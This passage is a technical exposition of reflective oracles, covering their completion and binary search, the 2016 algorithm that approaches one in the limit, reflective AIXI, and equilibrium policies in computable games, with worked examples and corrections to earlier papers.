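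In effect, the oracle treats the program as if it had an output. In this step, called completion, it takes the probability that the program never answers and reassigns it to actual outputs, which turns a semimeasure into a probability measure. According to jessicata, an earlier version of Fallenstein's oracle instead answered 0 about every program that does not halt for all oracles, which made it harder to define a version of Solomonoff's method.

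The earlier program outputs 1 with probability ½ and otherwise runs another program x, outputting 0 only if x halts. If x never halts, eval in the existence proof may be any number from ½ to 1. If it is 0.8, for example, the oracle answers 1 to every query with p below 0.8 and 0 to every query with p above it, just as it would for a program that outputs 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 with probability 0.2. If x halts, eval must be ½. But eval may also be ½ if x never halts, so the oracle's answers need not reveal whether x halts.

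A program can find this crossover point by binary search. It starts with p = ½ and moves up if the answer is 1 and down if it is 0, halving the remaining interval each time. In the example the queries and answers are:

| p | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 0.8125 | 0.78125 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ten queries determine the crossover point to within about a thousandth. If p equals the crossover point, the answer may be random, but the search still converges. With a crossover at ½, for example, a first answer of 1 moves the search up to 0.75, but every later answer is 0, which moves it back towards ½. The search finishes at any required precision because it queries the oracle about the program and never runs the program itself.

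The answers are also the binary digits of the crossover point, since 0.8 is 0.11001… in binary. A program can use them to draw an output with the completed probabilities. After each answer, it tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the program outputs that answer and stops; otherwise it makes the next query. The k-th answer becomes the output with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so the program outputs 1 with exactly the probability that the digits represent. It needs two tosses on average, however long the original program would have run.

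Unlike rescaling, completion works even for a program that never outputs anything. But it depends on the program's text as well as its output probabilities. Wyeth and colleagues note that an oracle may complete two programs differently even if both give the same semimeasure.

### One crossover point or many

In 2016, Leike and colleagues defined a reflective oracle by the two conditions alone, for programs with outputs 0 and 1. This definition allows oracles without a single crossover point. In the example where x never halts, the conditions don't restrict the oracle's answers for p between ½ and 1, so an oracle could answer 1 at 0.6, 0 at 0.7 and toss a coin at 0.8.

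The result of the binary search is then random, so Leike and colleagues define the completed probability as the average result. Suppose an oracle answers 1 at p = ½ and tosses a fair coin for every p between ½ and 1. The search ends at a point drawn uniformly from that range, so the completed probability of the output 1 is ¾.

Wyeth and colleagues define "step reflective oracles" as oracles with a single crossover point. They trace this stricter definition to 2015, though for programs that may not halt, the 2015 papers state only the two looser conditions. The single point comes from the existence proof, where it is eval(M). For programs that always output 0 or 1, the two definitions are equivalent.

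The difference matters when programs can output more than two symbols. Wyeth and colleagues then require one crossover point for each symbol, with the points adding up to 1. Under the looser rule, the oracle could treat the query about each symbol separately, so the resulting probabilities might not sum to 1. However, they acknowledge that Leike's version slightly simplifies the proof that some reflective oracle is limit computable.

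### Reflective AIXI

The second paper, *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015), applied the oracle to learning by replacing the ordinary programs in Solomonoff's method with programs that may call a reflective oracle. Each hypothesis is a program that takes the sequence of bits so far and outputs the next bit. Fallenstein had shown in a forum post, *single bit reflective oracles are enough*, that questions about one bit at a time suffice, even though the hypotheses concern infinite sequences.

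To predict the next bit, the method draws a program at random according to the prior and completes it so that it always answers. It accepts the program with the probability that the program would have produced the sequence so far, and otherwise draws again. The accepted program supplies the next bit. This has the same effect as Bayes' rule. Suppose the only hypotheses are "always 1" and "a fair coin", with equal weights, and the sequence so far is 1, 1, 1. The method accepts "always 1" every time it draws it, but accepts "a fair coin" only one time in eight. The accepted hypothesis is therefore "always 1" with probability 8/9, and the next bit is 1 with probability 8/9 + 1/18, or about 94%.

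The predictor is a program that calls the oracle, so it is among its own hypotheses. According to Fallenstein and colleagues, its predictions converge to the true probabilities in every environment that such programs can generate. One of these environments calls the predictor and outputs whichever bit the predictor gives the lower probability. An ordinary program could not predict an environment that did this to it. Here the predictor ends up giving each bit a probability of ½, which is correct because the oracle's random answers make the environment output each bit with equal probability.

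Reflective AIXI chooses actions using such a mixture over environments. Its hypotheses include worlds that contain other reflective AIXIs. According to the presentation of the paper, it "roughly" plays a Nash equilibrium if it learns that it is in one of these worlds. This claim is weaker than a theorem that it will learn that it is in such a world. Leike and colleagues note that the paper stated without proof that programs with the oracle can carry out optimal policies. They proved it a year later.

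The argument that excludes ordinary AIXI from its own class of environments fails for reflective AIXI, because an environment cannot always compute the agent's next action. With the oracle, the environment can run the agent's program, but when the agent is indifferent between actions, the run gives only an independent sample of its action. Suppose the environment gives reward 1 if the agent's action differs from that sample and 0 otherwise. If the agent knows this and prefers one action, the other would earn more reward, so it must choose each with probability ½. It then gets the reward half the time, and no policy would do better in that environment.

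Reflective AIXI is still not a program that could run on a computer. In their slides presenting the paper in July 2015, Fallenstein and colleagues gave no version with limited computing time and acknowledged that the real world has no reflective oracles. Long before, Hutter had defined AIXItl, a computable relative of AIXI that considers only programs up to a given length and running time. A later forum post, *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles*, sketches an oracle that might allow a similarly limited version of reflective AIXI.

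Restricting the oracle to programs that finish in polynomial time would not be enough, because a program could simulate a longer computation for n steps and, if that had not finished, call the oracle about itself with an exponentially larger n. Each call would allow exponentially more time, until the oracle was answering questions about computations of any length. The post therefore requires every further call to stay within the time limit of the first. Only finitely many queries can then refer to one another, and the author expected consistent answers to exist and to be computable. The author also thought that a reflective AIXItl could "probably" be built on this but did not build one. A commenter objected that the existence proof for these oracles was not yet rigorous.

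## 2016: an algorithm that approaches a reflective oracle

The 2015 proof shows that a reflective oracle exists but gives no way to find one. A year later, Leike and colleagues described a program that finds one in the limit. It guesses some of the oracle's answers, tests the guesses as far as finite time allows, and backtracks when a test fails. Its guesses for each query converge to the answer given by one fixed reflective oracle.

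### Guessing finitely many answers

The method uses a numbered list q₁, q₂, q₃, … of all queries. A program can generate this list because each query consists of a program, an input and a rational threshold, all of which are finite texts. A k-partial oracle is a guess at the probability of answering 1 for each of the first k queries. Each probability must be a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ, so the possible values are 0, ½ and 1 when k = 1, and there are 1,025 possible values when k = 10.

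The method tests a guess by running programs with the partial oracle in place of a complete one. It stops every program after k steps, or earlier if the program makes a query beyond the k-th. If the guess assigns a query the value v, the program receives the answer 1 with probability v − 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹ and the answer 0 with probability 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, where a negative number counts as 0. With the remaining probability, the run ends without output. Each query therefore reduces the program's output probability by up to 2⁻ᵏ.

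This loss compensates for rounding. Suppose a reflective oracle answers 1 to some query with probability 1/3, and program M makes this query and outputs the opposite of the answer. M then outputs 1 with probability 2/3, so the oracle must answer 0 when asked whether that probability is above 0.7. On a grid of quarters, 1/3 is rounded to 1/4. Without the loss, M would now output 1 with probability 3/4 and the oracle would have to answer 1, so a correct oracle would fail the test because of rounding alone. With the loss, which is 1/8 per answer at level 2, M outputs 1 with probability 5/8 and 0 with probability 1/8, and either answer passes the test. In general, the loss ensures that a program never outputs a symbol with higher probability when it uses a rounded reflective oracle than when it uses the original.

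A k-partial oracle is partially reflective if it meets the two conditions for a reflective oracle on the first k queries, using these reduced probabilities. A program can check this in finite time by adding up the probabilities of all possible runs, because only finitely many coin tosses and oracle calls fit within k steps. But the check places no constraint on the oracle's answers about a program that has not finished within k steps, so a guess may pass only because k is too small to reveal its errors.

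### Extending a guess or going back

A (k + 1)-partial oracle extends a k-partial one if none of the first k values changes by more than 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹. The permitted change halves at each level, so the changes to each of these values after level k add up to at most 2⁻ᵏ. The values therefore converge along any infinite sequence of extensions.

The search begins with a 1-partial oracle that passes the test. From a k-partial oracle, it looks for a partially reflective extension at the next level. There are at most 3ᵏ(2ᵏ⁺¹ + 1) extensions to try, because each old value can stay the same or move one grid step up or down, and the new query can take any of 2ᵏ⁺¹ + 1 values. The search continues from an extension that passes, or, if none does, abandons the k-partial oracle and returns to the previous level for another candidate.

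The search never runs out of candidates, because at least one endless path exists. Any reflective oracle gives such a path if, for each k, its first k answers are rounded to the nearest multiples of 2⁻ᵏ. Each rounded version passes the test because of the loss, and each extends the one before. The list of queries includes programs that never halt, but Fallenstein and colleagues had already proved that reflective oracles exist for these too.

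The search also cannot keep returning to the same level forever. At level 1 it has three values to choose from. If no endless path starts from a value, that value has only finitely many continuations, because with finitely many extensions at each step, infinitely many continuations would imply an endless path. The search therefore exhausts them and abandons the value for good. If an endless path does start from a value, the search never exhausts its continuations and so never abandons it. The search therefore returns to level 1 at most twice. Once its choice at level 1 is final, the same argument applies to level 2, then to level 3, and so on.

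The program's current guess for a query is the value in its current partial oracle, or 0 if that partial oracle does not cover the query. Once the choice at level n is final, the guesses for the first n queries stay within 2⁻ⁿ of their values at that level. The guesses therefore converge, but nothing indicates when a choice has become final.

Leike and colleagues call their existence proof constructive. The search is explicit, but the proof that it can always continue assumes a reflective oracle exists, which the 2015 fixed-point theorem established. Without that theorem, one could still run the search but would not know that it never runs out of candidates.

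### How long a wrong guess can last

The self-contradicting program L shows how the search can go wrong and recover. Let q₁ be the query whether L outputs 1 with probability above ½, and suppose L takes s steps to make this query and output the opposite of the answer. Every reflective oracle answers q₁ with a fair coin toss, so the search must end up at ½.

Below level s, the test stops L before L outputs anything, so every value passes. From level s on, L outputs 1 with probability 1 − v − 2⁻ᵏ⁻¹, where v is the guessed value. If v is ½ − 2⁻ᵏ or less, this probability is above ½, so v would have to be 1 to pass. If v is ½ + 2⁻ᵏ or more, L outputs 0 with probability above ½, so v would have to be 0 to pass. Only v = ½ passes, because L then outputs each symbol with probability slightly below ½.

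In this example, the search tries small values first, starting with 0. The table shows what happens when s is 4, which is too few steps for a real program but keeps the numbers small.

| Level | Grid step | Highest value reachable from 0 | Values for q₁ that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 | all |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | all |
| 3 | 1/8 | 3/8 | all |
| 4 | 1/16 | 7/16 | only 1/2 |

Starting from 0, the highest value the search can reach at any level s is ½ − 2⁻ˢ, which is one grid step too low. The search must therefore try every continuation of 0 and then return to level 1. Starting from 1 fails in the same way, because the lowest reachable value is ½ + 2⁻ˢ. The value must be ½ at every level, since any other value is at least one grid step away from ½ and the permitted change is only half a step.

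Leike et al. and Wyeth et al. both write that there are exactly two 1-partial oracles. But their definitions give three, and the search in this example would fail without the third, which gives q₁ the value ½.

The number s can be arbitrarily large. If L first counts to a billion, a wrong value for q₁ can pass the tests at a billion levels before the search finds the error. So passing many tests does not show that a guess is close to the right value.

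### The size of the search

A partial oracle at level k assigns one of 2ᵏ + 1 values to each of k queries, so there are (2ᵏ + 1)ᵏ partial oracles at that level.

| Level k | Values per query | Partial oracles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 25 |
| 3 | 9 | 729 |
| 5 | 33 | about 39 million |
| 10 | 1,025 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

Level 10 covers only ten queries and runs each program for at most ten steps, but a computer that tested 10¹⁸ partial oracles per second would need about 40,000 years to test all those at that level. The search does not have to test them all, because rejecting one partial oracle also rules out the paths that lead through it. But it can still have to test a large share of them. If s is 10 in the example and the other queries impose no conditions yet, the search has to reject 512 × 1,025⁹ candidates at level 10, about half of the total, before it gives up its first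 guess.

### Why the limit is reflective

Let O be the oracle whose answer probabilities are the limits of the guesses. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.6 when it uses O, and a query asks whether this probability is above ½. The program outputs 1 with probability at least 0.55 within some finite number of steps, say a thousand. In those thousand steps it can make only finitely many different queries. At a high enough level, the partial oracle covers all of them, its values are close to those of O, and the loss per call is tiny, so the program also outputs 1 with probability above ½ in the test. From that level on, the test requires the answer 1, so O answers 1 too. The same argument works for the output 0 and for every other threshold.

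Leike and colleagues argue slightly differently and make an error in one step. With their constants, a program's output probabilities in the test can fall from one level to the next, although they claim this never happens. For example, if the value for a query moves from ½ at level 2 to ⅜ at level 3, the probability of receiving the answer 1 falls from 0.375 to 0.3125. Their proof that the probabilities never fall uses a loss of 2⁻ᵏ per answer, twice the loss in their definition. Wyeth and colleagues use 2⁻ᵏ in the definition as well, which makes the claim true. The theorem holds with either constant, because the argument above only requires the loss to approach zero as the level rises.

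The larger loss makes the test more lenient. In the example, ½ − 2⁻ᵏ and ½ + 2⁻ᵏ now pass too, so a search that starts from 0 can approach ½ through ¼, ⅜, 7/16 and so on without returning to level 1. The search still has to backtrack if it stays at 0 on level 2.

The search approaches only one of many reflective oracles, determined by the order of the queries and the order in which it tries the candidates. Suppose the first query concerns a program that outputs whatever the oracle answers about it, so that 0, ½ and 1 are all consistent answers. The search settles on 0 if it tries small values first and on 1 if it tries large values first. Players who want to approach the same oracle by running the search must therefore agree on both orders.

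### Why there is no computable rate of convergence

A better algorithm could be faster, but no algorithm can estimate a reflective oracle's answers to a precision chosen in advance. If one could, we could write a program D that estimates, to within 1/3, the probability that the oracle answers 1 when asked whether D outputs 1 with probability above 1/2. D outputs 0 if the estimate is above 1/2, and 1 otherwise.

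D never calls the oracle and always gives the same output. If that output is 1, the oracle must answer 1 with certainty, so the estimate is at least 2/3 and D outputs 0. If the output is 0, the oracle must answer 0 with certainty, so the estimate is at most 1/3 and D outputs 1. Both cases are contradictions, so no reflective oracle is estimable. The program L avoids this contradiction because it receives only one random answer from the oracle, whereas D estimates the probability of the oracle's answer.

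Therefore, no program can calculate how long the search must run before a guess reaches a given precision. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) makes this explicit by defining limit computability as convergence "with no computable rate of convergence required".

Any computable rule for stopping the search leaves infinitely many guesses off by more than 1/3. Suppose a rule, such as stopping after 2ⁱ steps for the i-th query, left only finitely many guesses off by that much. We could then correct those guesses with a finite table, and letting D use the corrected guesses would give a contradiction.

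### Reflective oracles and the halting problem

With a halting oracle, a program can estimate, to any precision, the answers of the oracle O that the search approaches. For a precision of 1/10, the program asks after each guess whether the search will ever move more than 1/10 away from it. This is a question about halting, because another program can run the search and halt if it finds such a move. Once the answer is no, the current guess is within 1/10 of the limit.

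No program can use O to decide halting. Suppose a program H could, outputting 1 with probability above ½ if program x halts and 0 with probability above ½ if it does not. When asked whether H outputs 1 on input x with probability above ½, O would then have to answer correctly with certainty. Any program with access to O would therefore have a reliable halting oracle. It could use this to estimate O's answer to a query about itself and then do the opposite, which leads to the same contradiction as D. O is therefore more powerful than any ordinary program but less powerful than a halting oracle.

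Leike and colleagues state this result for a program that outputs 1 with probability below ½ when x does not halt. Read literally, that statement is false, because a program that runs x and outputs 1 if x halts meets the requirement without an oracle. It outputs nothing when x runs forever. Their proof depends on the stronger requirement used above, that H probably outputs 0 when x does not halt.

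They also state the result only for a single program that would have to work with every reflective oracle. A construction by Wyeth and colleagues implies that some reflective oracles can be used to determine which programs halt. If a program N runs forever on every input and never calls the oracle, the conditions for a reflective oracle do not restrict the answers about N. Those answers can be the ones that would be correct if N output 1 on input x when program x halts, and 0 when it does not. Wyeth and colleagues show that one can fix the answers about N in any such way and still find an oracle that is reflective on all queries. A single query about N then decides whether x halts.

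The argument about H shows that this oracle is not limit computable, although the halting problem is. Leike and colleagues attribute their result to the oracle's random answers, which they say remove the information needed to decide halting. But the oracle that reveals halting also answers some queries at random, such as those about L, so randomness alone cannot explain the result.

The same construction can build any probability measure into some reflective oracle's answers about N. There are uncountably many measures, and each oracle makes only countably many of them computable, so there are uncountably many reflective oracles. The 2016 theorem guarantees that some of these are limit computable, but most are not, because each limit-computable oracle needs a program that converges to it and there are only countably many programs.

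Computability theory has a similar result for ordinary oracles, which always give the same answer to the same question. The survey *Probabilistic Inductive Inference* describes oracles that can extend any program with outputs 0 and 1 to one that always gives an answer, and notes that some of these oracles cannot decide whether programs halt. A reflective oracle allows the same kind of extension, except that the answers may be random where the original program gives none.

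This can be enough to beat an opponent to which no program is a best response. Dargaj and Simonsen's test-setting opponent, for example, requires player 1 to cooperate in round 2ᵗ if program t outputs 0 on its own number and to defect if it outputs anything else. Player 1 can query the oracle about a program that runs t on t's number, then outputs 1 if t outputs 0 and 0 if t outputs anything else. Player 1 passes every test if it cooperates when the oracle answers 1 and defects otherwise, and it doesn't need to know whether t halts.

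### More symbols and merging paths

The 2016 search covers programs that output 0 or 1, so agents with more than two actions or percepts must encode them as bit strings. Leike and colleagues assume only two actions when they apply the oracle to agents. Wyeth and colleagues extend the search to any finite set of output symbols. According to the forum post *New Paper on Reflective Oracles & Grain of Truth Problem*, this extension is one of the new results in Wyeth and colleagues' paper, but the paper mostly spells out definitions and algorithms left implicit in 2016. The paper had not been published in a journal when the post appeared.

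With more symbols, the oracle answers each query separately for every symbol, and the symbols' crossover points must add up to 1. To ensure this in the limit, Wyeth and colleagues add three conditions that a partial oracle must meet for each program and input:

- For each symbol, the value never rises as the threshold rises.
- For each symbol, at most one threshold has a value strictly between 0 and 1.
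- The highest thresholds with value 1, one for each symbol, add up to at most 1, and the lowest thresholds with value 0 add up to at least 1.

If none of a symbol's thresholds has value 1 yet, its highest threshold with value 1 counts as 0. If none has value 0, its lowest threshold with value 0 counts as 1.

Suppose a program is meant to output rock, paper or scissors but runs forever. A guess might give the value 1 to rock at threshold 0.5, to paper at 0.4 and to scissors at 0.2. The two original conditions allow this because the program outputs nothing. The third condition rules it out because the crossover points would have to be at least 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, which add up to 1.1.

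As the search adds more thresholds, the highest threshold with value 1 and the lowest with value 0 approach each crossover point from below and above. The highest thresholds with value 1 never sum to more than 1, and the lowest with value 0 never sum to less than 1, so the crossover points sum to exactly 1.

The second condition leaves at most one threshold where the oracle may randomize. If the value there is strictly between 0 and 1 at level k, it is at least 2⁻ᵏ away from both. The changes from level k to any later level total less than 2⁻ᵏ, so the value stays strictly between 0 and 1 at every later level, though it may approach 0 or 1 in the limit. That threshold is the symbol's crossover point from level k on. The extended search therefore approaches an oracle with a single crossover point even when there are only two symbols, and the completed probability no longer has to be an average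 over random search results.

Players and environments produce different kinds of output, such as actions and percepts, and players may have different sets of actions. Wyeth and colleagues use one oracle for all of these outputs and assign a type to each symbol. Separate oracles would not work, because they would have to answer questions about programs that call the other oracles. With typed symbols, the crossover points must add up to 1 within each type. If a program that should choose an action outputs a percept, the oracle treats this as no output and reassigns its probability to the actions. Their existence proof needs almost no changes for typed symbols. Their proof of limit computability is written for a single set of symbols, so extending it to typed symbols would require the condition on the sums to hold within each type.

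Wyeth and colleagues also correct Leike and colleagues' description of the search graph as a tree. It is a directed acyclic graph, in which paths never loop back but can merge. They can merge because a partial oracle may extend several at the previous level, whereas in a tree it would extend only one. For example, the value ¼ at level 2 lies within the permitted distance of both 0 and ½ at level 1. If all k old values lie halfway between points of the coarser grid, a partial oracle at level k + 1 extends 2ᵏ different ones at level k.

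Backtracking still ends at every level, because only finitely many paths lead to each level. The search can save work by recording which partial oracles it has exhausted. In the example with L, it tries every partial oracle with the value ¼ at level 2 before rejecting 0 at level 1, so it can skip them when it starts again from ½.

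## 2016: equilibrium policies when the game is known

With a reflective oracle, a program can act optimally in any environment that programs with the same oracle can generate, and several such programs can act optimally against one another. In 2016 Leike and colleagues used this to show that every computable game has an exact equilibrium in limit-computable policies. An ordinary program can find an approximate equilibrium in finite time, but its policies may be close to optimal only when judged from the start of play.

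### One query per move

Suppose an agent has two actions, α and β, and knows its environment, which is a program that may call the oracle. After a given history, V(α) is the value of taking α now and acting optimally from then on, and V(β) is the same for β.

The oracle makes both values estimable. A binary search gives the completed probability of each possible percept. The agent's program can then look ahead to a finite horizon, as it would in a computable environment. To know how much the later rounds could add, it has to estimate Γₜ, the sum of all the remaining weights, so Wyeth and colleagues assume that Γₜ is estimable. Being able to estimate each weight would not be enough. Suppose the weight of round t is the sum of 2⁻ⁿ over all programs n that halt at exactly step t. A program can estimate each of these weights, but knowing their total would be enough to determine which programs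 halt.

Estimates cannot settle which action is better when the two values may be equal. Leike and colleagues therefore use an auxiliary program T, which outputs 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1) / 2.

The agent queries the oracle about whether T outputs 1 with probability above ½. It takes α if the answer is 1 and β if the answer is 0. This is Fallenstein and colleagues' rule for one-shot games, except that the values now cover the whole future, including the agent's own later choices.

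T can only estimate this probability, but it can still output 1 with the required probability. It uses coin tosses to draw a random number between 0 and 1, digit by digit, and outputs 1 once the number is clearly below the required probability or 0 once it is clearly above. The number equals the required probability with probability zero, so T almost surely stops.

Suppose that in matching pennies, player 2 is certain to play heads this round and will toss a coin in every later one. With discount factor 0.9, heads has value 0.55 for player 1 and tails 0.45, so T outputs 1 with probability 0.55 and the oracle must answer "heads". If the two values differed by only 10⁻¹², T would output 1 with probability ½ + 5 × 10⁻¹³, and the oracle would still have to choose the better action with certainty. Detecting that difference by running T repeatedly and counting its outputs would take around 10²⁴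 runs.

If the values are equal, T outputs 1 with probability exactly ½ and the oracle may give either answer. Both actions are then optimal, so the agent acts optimally either way. An agent with more than two actions compares them in turn, as in one-shot games, and needs one fewer query than it has actions.

Leike and Hutter had shown that an optimal policy for a known semicomputable environment may not be limit-computable. Completion changes the problem, because the agent now plans for an environment that never stops producing percepts. The policy is optimal in this completed environment, but other actions may earn more reward if the percepts do stop.

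### Why the policy randomizes

Every environment has a deterministic optimal policy, but the policy just described may randomize because the oracle may answer a tied query at random. Leike and colleagues remark that even programs with the oracle typically cannot compute a deterministic optimal policy. They do not prove this, but a diagonal argument shows it for one environment.

All programs that may call the oracle can be listed as T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on. In round t, the environment gives Tₜ the agent's history, uses the oracle to draw an action from the completed program, and gives the agent a reward of 1 if its own action differs and 0 if it matches. The discount factor is ½. If Tₜ is a deterministic policy, an agent that follows it gets 0 in round t when it could have had 1, which would have added ½ to its value. The choice in round t can also affect later rounds, but by at most ¼, since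 the agent can always secure half of the later rewards by tossing coins. Therefore no deterministic policy on the list is optimal.

The list also includes the randomizing optimal policy, which has to randomize in its own round, as reflective AIXI does when an environment rewards it for differing from a sample of its own action.

### Programs that know their own text

In a game, agent 1's optimal policy depends on agent 2's, which depends on agent 1's, so it is not obvious that there is a set of policies in which each is optimal against the rest. The 2016 paper left the existence proof to Leike's thesis, which defines the agents' programs in terms of one another. Wyeth and colleagues later made the construction explicit using Kleene's theorem that a program can obtain its own source code.

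The construction begins with two routines that only manipulate program text. The first takes the programs of the game and all the agents and writes a program for agent i's subjective environment. The second takes an environment's program and writes the optimal policy for it, which makes one query per move. Applying the first routine and then the second gives a routine Fᵢ that turns a list of all the agents' programs into a best response for agent i.

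Let P be a program that receives an agent's number i and a history. P obtains its own text and uses it to write the texts of P(1), P(2), …, P(n), where P(j) is P with the number j filled in. It then applies Fᵢ to these texts to get a policy N, and runs N on the history. So P(i) acts as N does, and N is a best response to the other programs on the list. This is true for every i, so the policies P(1), …, P(n) form a Nash equilibrium.

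As in the one-shot games, P(i) never runs another agent's program. Neither does its auxiliary program, which finds the probabilities of the other agents' actions by binary search, using further queries to the oracle. Every program therefore stops, even though its text refers to all the others.

Repeated matching pennies shows what these programs do. Each player can secure a value of ½ after any history by tossing coins, and the two values always add up to 1, so at an equilibrium both are exactly ½ from every round onward. If player 2 plays heads with probability b in the current round, then player 1's auxiliary program outputs 1 with probability

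½ + 0.05 × (2b − 1)

when the discount factor is 0.9. This is above ½ exactly when b is, so each round works like the one-shot game, and both programs always toss a fair coin, as Leike notes any pair of optimal policies must.

The theorem covers every game that a program with a reflective oracle can generate. Each such game has an equilibrium in which every agent's policy is a best response to the others' policies and can be carried out by a program with the same oracle. Which equilibrium the agents play depends on the oracle.

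Limit computability follows almost immediately. With two actions, the probability π(α | h) that agent i takes action α after history h is the probability that the oracle answers 1 to a single query about agent i's auxiliary program and h. When the game is computable, we can use the oracle that the 2016 search converges to, so the search's successive guesses for that query converge to π(α | h). With more actions, we need a few queries instead of one.

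The guesses are still of little use to a player. At level k, the search has assigned values only to the first k queries. With two actions and two percepts, an agent has 349,525 decision points in the first ten rounds, each with its own query, so the search must reach at least level 349,525 before it has a guess for all of them. The number of partial oracles at that level has about 37 billion digits.

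### Threats and impossible histories

Both Leike and colleagues and Wyeth and colleagues call the equilibrium subgame perfect because P(i) chooses a best action after any history it receives, even one that play never reaches. An agent that had threatened to ruin the game if another player made a certain move would relent after that move, because relenting would have the higher value.

This is right for histories that an agent avoids through its own choices, since its own policy cancels out of its subjective environment. Histories that the other agents' policies rule out are harder. Wyeth and colleagues write the probability of the next percept as a fraction whose denominator is the probability of what the agent has seen so far. If the others' policies make that history impossible, the fraction is 0/0. They define an environment only after histories of positive probability, so the definition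 does not determine a best action after an impossible one.

This can matter even in a small game. Player 1 either stays out of a market or enters, and player 2 sees which. If player 1 stays out, it gets ¼ and player 2 gets 1. If it enters, player 2 can share the market, which gives each of them ½, or fight, which gives both 0. Sharing is better for player 2 than fighting, so player 1 should enter. But suppose player 1's policy is to stay out. Entry then has probability 0, so player 2's prospects after an entry are 0/0, a fraction that a program would never finish calculating. If the oracle completes the calculation, the result may be anything, including a payoff of 1 for fighting. Player 2 would then fight, so an empty threat makes it right for player 1 to stay out.

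The repair is simple if everyone sees every move, as in this example. The program can work out the next percept from the rules of the game and the others' policies after that history, without dividing. The equilibrium is then subgame perfect. If some moves are hidden, an agent who observes something that had probability zero also needs a belief about how it happened, which the rules do not provide.

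Economists handle such cases with a stricter notion, sequential equilibrium, which *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) uses for an infinite discounted game. In a sequential equilibrium, agents' beliefs after an observation that had probability zero are limits of the beliefs they would hold if every action had some small probability. The proofs for reflective oracles don't take such limits, so for games with hidden moves they establish a Nash equilibrium, but not sensible behavior after every probability-zero observation.

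### An approximate equilibrium in finite time

Players who accept an ε-Nash equilibrium from the start of play do not need an oracle if the game is computable, they know its rules, and they discount future rewards. Because distant rounds hardly count, the game can be cut off after finitely many rounds, and a program can approximate an equilibrium of the resulting finite game by exhaustive search.

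*Local Distributed Algorithms for Selfish Agents* (2016) extends the cut-off argument from repeated games to extensive-form games. It shows that an ε-equilibrium of the shortened game is an (ε + w)-equilibrium of the infinite game, where w is the weight of the missing rounds. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026) includes a similar calculation. The closest match to the algorithm below is in *Algorithms for Equilibria in Concurrent Stopping Games* (2026), where players follow an equilibrium for a fixed number of steps and then switch to policies that ignore the past. No published proof seems to cover arbitrary computable games that depend on the whole history, so the derivation below combines these known parts.

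Suppose two players have two actions and two percepts each, the discount factor is 0.9, and ε = 0.1. The rounds after the 36th have 0.9³⁶ of the total weight, or about 0.0225, and 36 is the smallest number of rounds that brings this below 0.025. If both players always take their first action after round 36, either could gain less than 0.025, discounted to the start, by acting differently in those rounds.

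The remaining game has 36 rounds and is finite, so it has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. Since the players remember everything they have seen, they can play this equilibrium by randomizing separately at each decision point. The equilibrium probabilities may be irrational, but rounding them to multiples of 1/2,500 changes each by at most 1/5,000. Over 36 rounds and two players, this lowers a player's value by at most 0.0144 and raises the value of the player's best alternative by at most 0.0072. So there is at least one pair of rounded policies where neither player can gain more than 0.0216 by changing policy alone.

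A program can find such a pair by trying pairs one at a time. For each player in a pair, it estimates how much more that player could earn in 36 rounds by switching policies while the other player's policy stays fixed. The game's probabilities are estimable, so the program can estimate this gain to within 0.01. It stops at the first pair for which neither player's estimated gain exceeds 0.05. The search is certain to end because the rounded equilibrium would pass, with estimated gains of at most 0.0316.

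| What a player may lose | At most |
|---|---|
| Gain that the program accepts by its estimate | 0.050 |
| Error in that estimate | 0.010 |
| Rounds after the 36th | 0.023 |
| Total | 0.083 |

The total is below 0.1, as required. The program never has to determine whether two values are exactly equal, because there is a gap between the gains it must accept and those it must reject. The same steps work for any number of players, any finite sets of actions and percepts, and any ε above 0.

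This search is finite but impractical. An agent has about 1.6 × 10²¹ decision points in 36 rounds, and the number of pairs of policies to try has around 10²² digits. Better algorithms exist for games with more structure. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the same kind of cut-off to extend results to infinite two-player zero-sum Markov games, though its slightly cruder bound would give 37 rounds here. In these games, the current state contains everything about the past that matters, and the number of steps needed to learn an approximate equilibrium grows only polynomially with the number of states. A general computable game has no such summary of the past, and the number of possible histories quadruples each round.

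### What the finite search misses

The policies from this search can be very poor in later rounds. In matching pennies, if "heads" is each player's first action, both players play heads forever from round 37. Player 2 then loses every round but could win every round by switching to tails, so its policy at that point falls short of a best response by the full value of 1. Measured from round 1, the same mistake lowers its value by at most 0.023.

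Repeating the search every few rounds does not always solve the problem. A player's best action now can depend on what the players will do later, and a new search may select an equilibrium that does not fit the earlier choices. In some computable games, no computable policies stay close to best responses after every history. The following example is again a derivation and uses the sets A and B from Dargaj and Simonsen's test-setting opponent. A contains the programs that output 0 on their own number, B contains those that output something else, and no program that always halts can separate the two.

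Over the opening rounds, chance draws a number n and reveals it to both players. They then take turns choosing left or right, and both see every move. A player earns a reward of 1 for a move if the other player's next move matches it. Meanwhile, the game runs program n with n as its input, one step per round. If the program halts, the player whose turn it is gets 1 for choosing left if the output was 0, or for choosing right if it was anything else. After that round, neither player receives any more reward.

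If program n outputs 0 after a thousand rounds, the player who moves in that round should choose left. The player who moves just before wants to match that choice, so they should also choose left, and so on back to the first move. If the program outputs something else, every player should choose right from the beginning. So if the players' policies were optimal after every history, the first move after n is known would separate A from B.

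Allowing small losses after every history does not make equilibrium policies computable. Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and every policy is within 0.001 of a best response after every history. The player who moves last then chooses the wrong side with probability below 1%. By backward induction, this probability stays below 1.3% at every earlier move, however long the program runs. An estimate of the first move's probabilities would therefore still separate A from B, so no such policies are computable. A computable ε-equilibrium is possible if losses are measured only from the start of the game, because the policies can break the chain of matching moves so late that discounting makes the loss very small.

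A simple program computes policies for this game in the limit. It guesses "left" for every move and changes to "right" if program n turns out to halt with an output other than 0, so it changes its guess at most once. Players who act on a guess before it has settled could still all choose the wrong side.

The finite search also isn't exact. Even a single agent in a known computable environment may have to rely on guesses that converge to the exact answer. In a known game, limit computability therefore provides exact best responses and, where every move is visible, best responses after every history.

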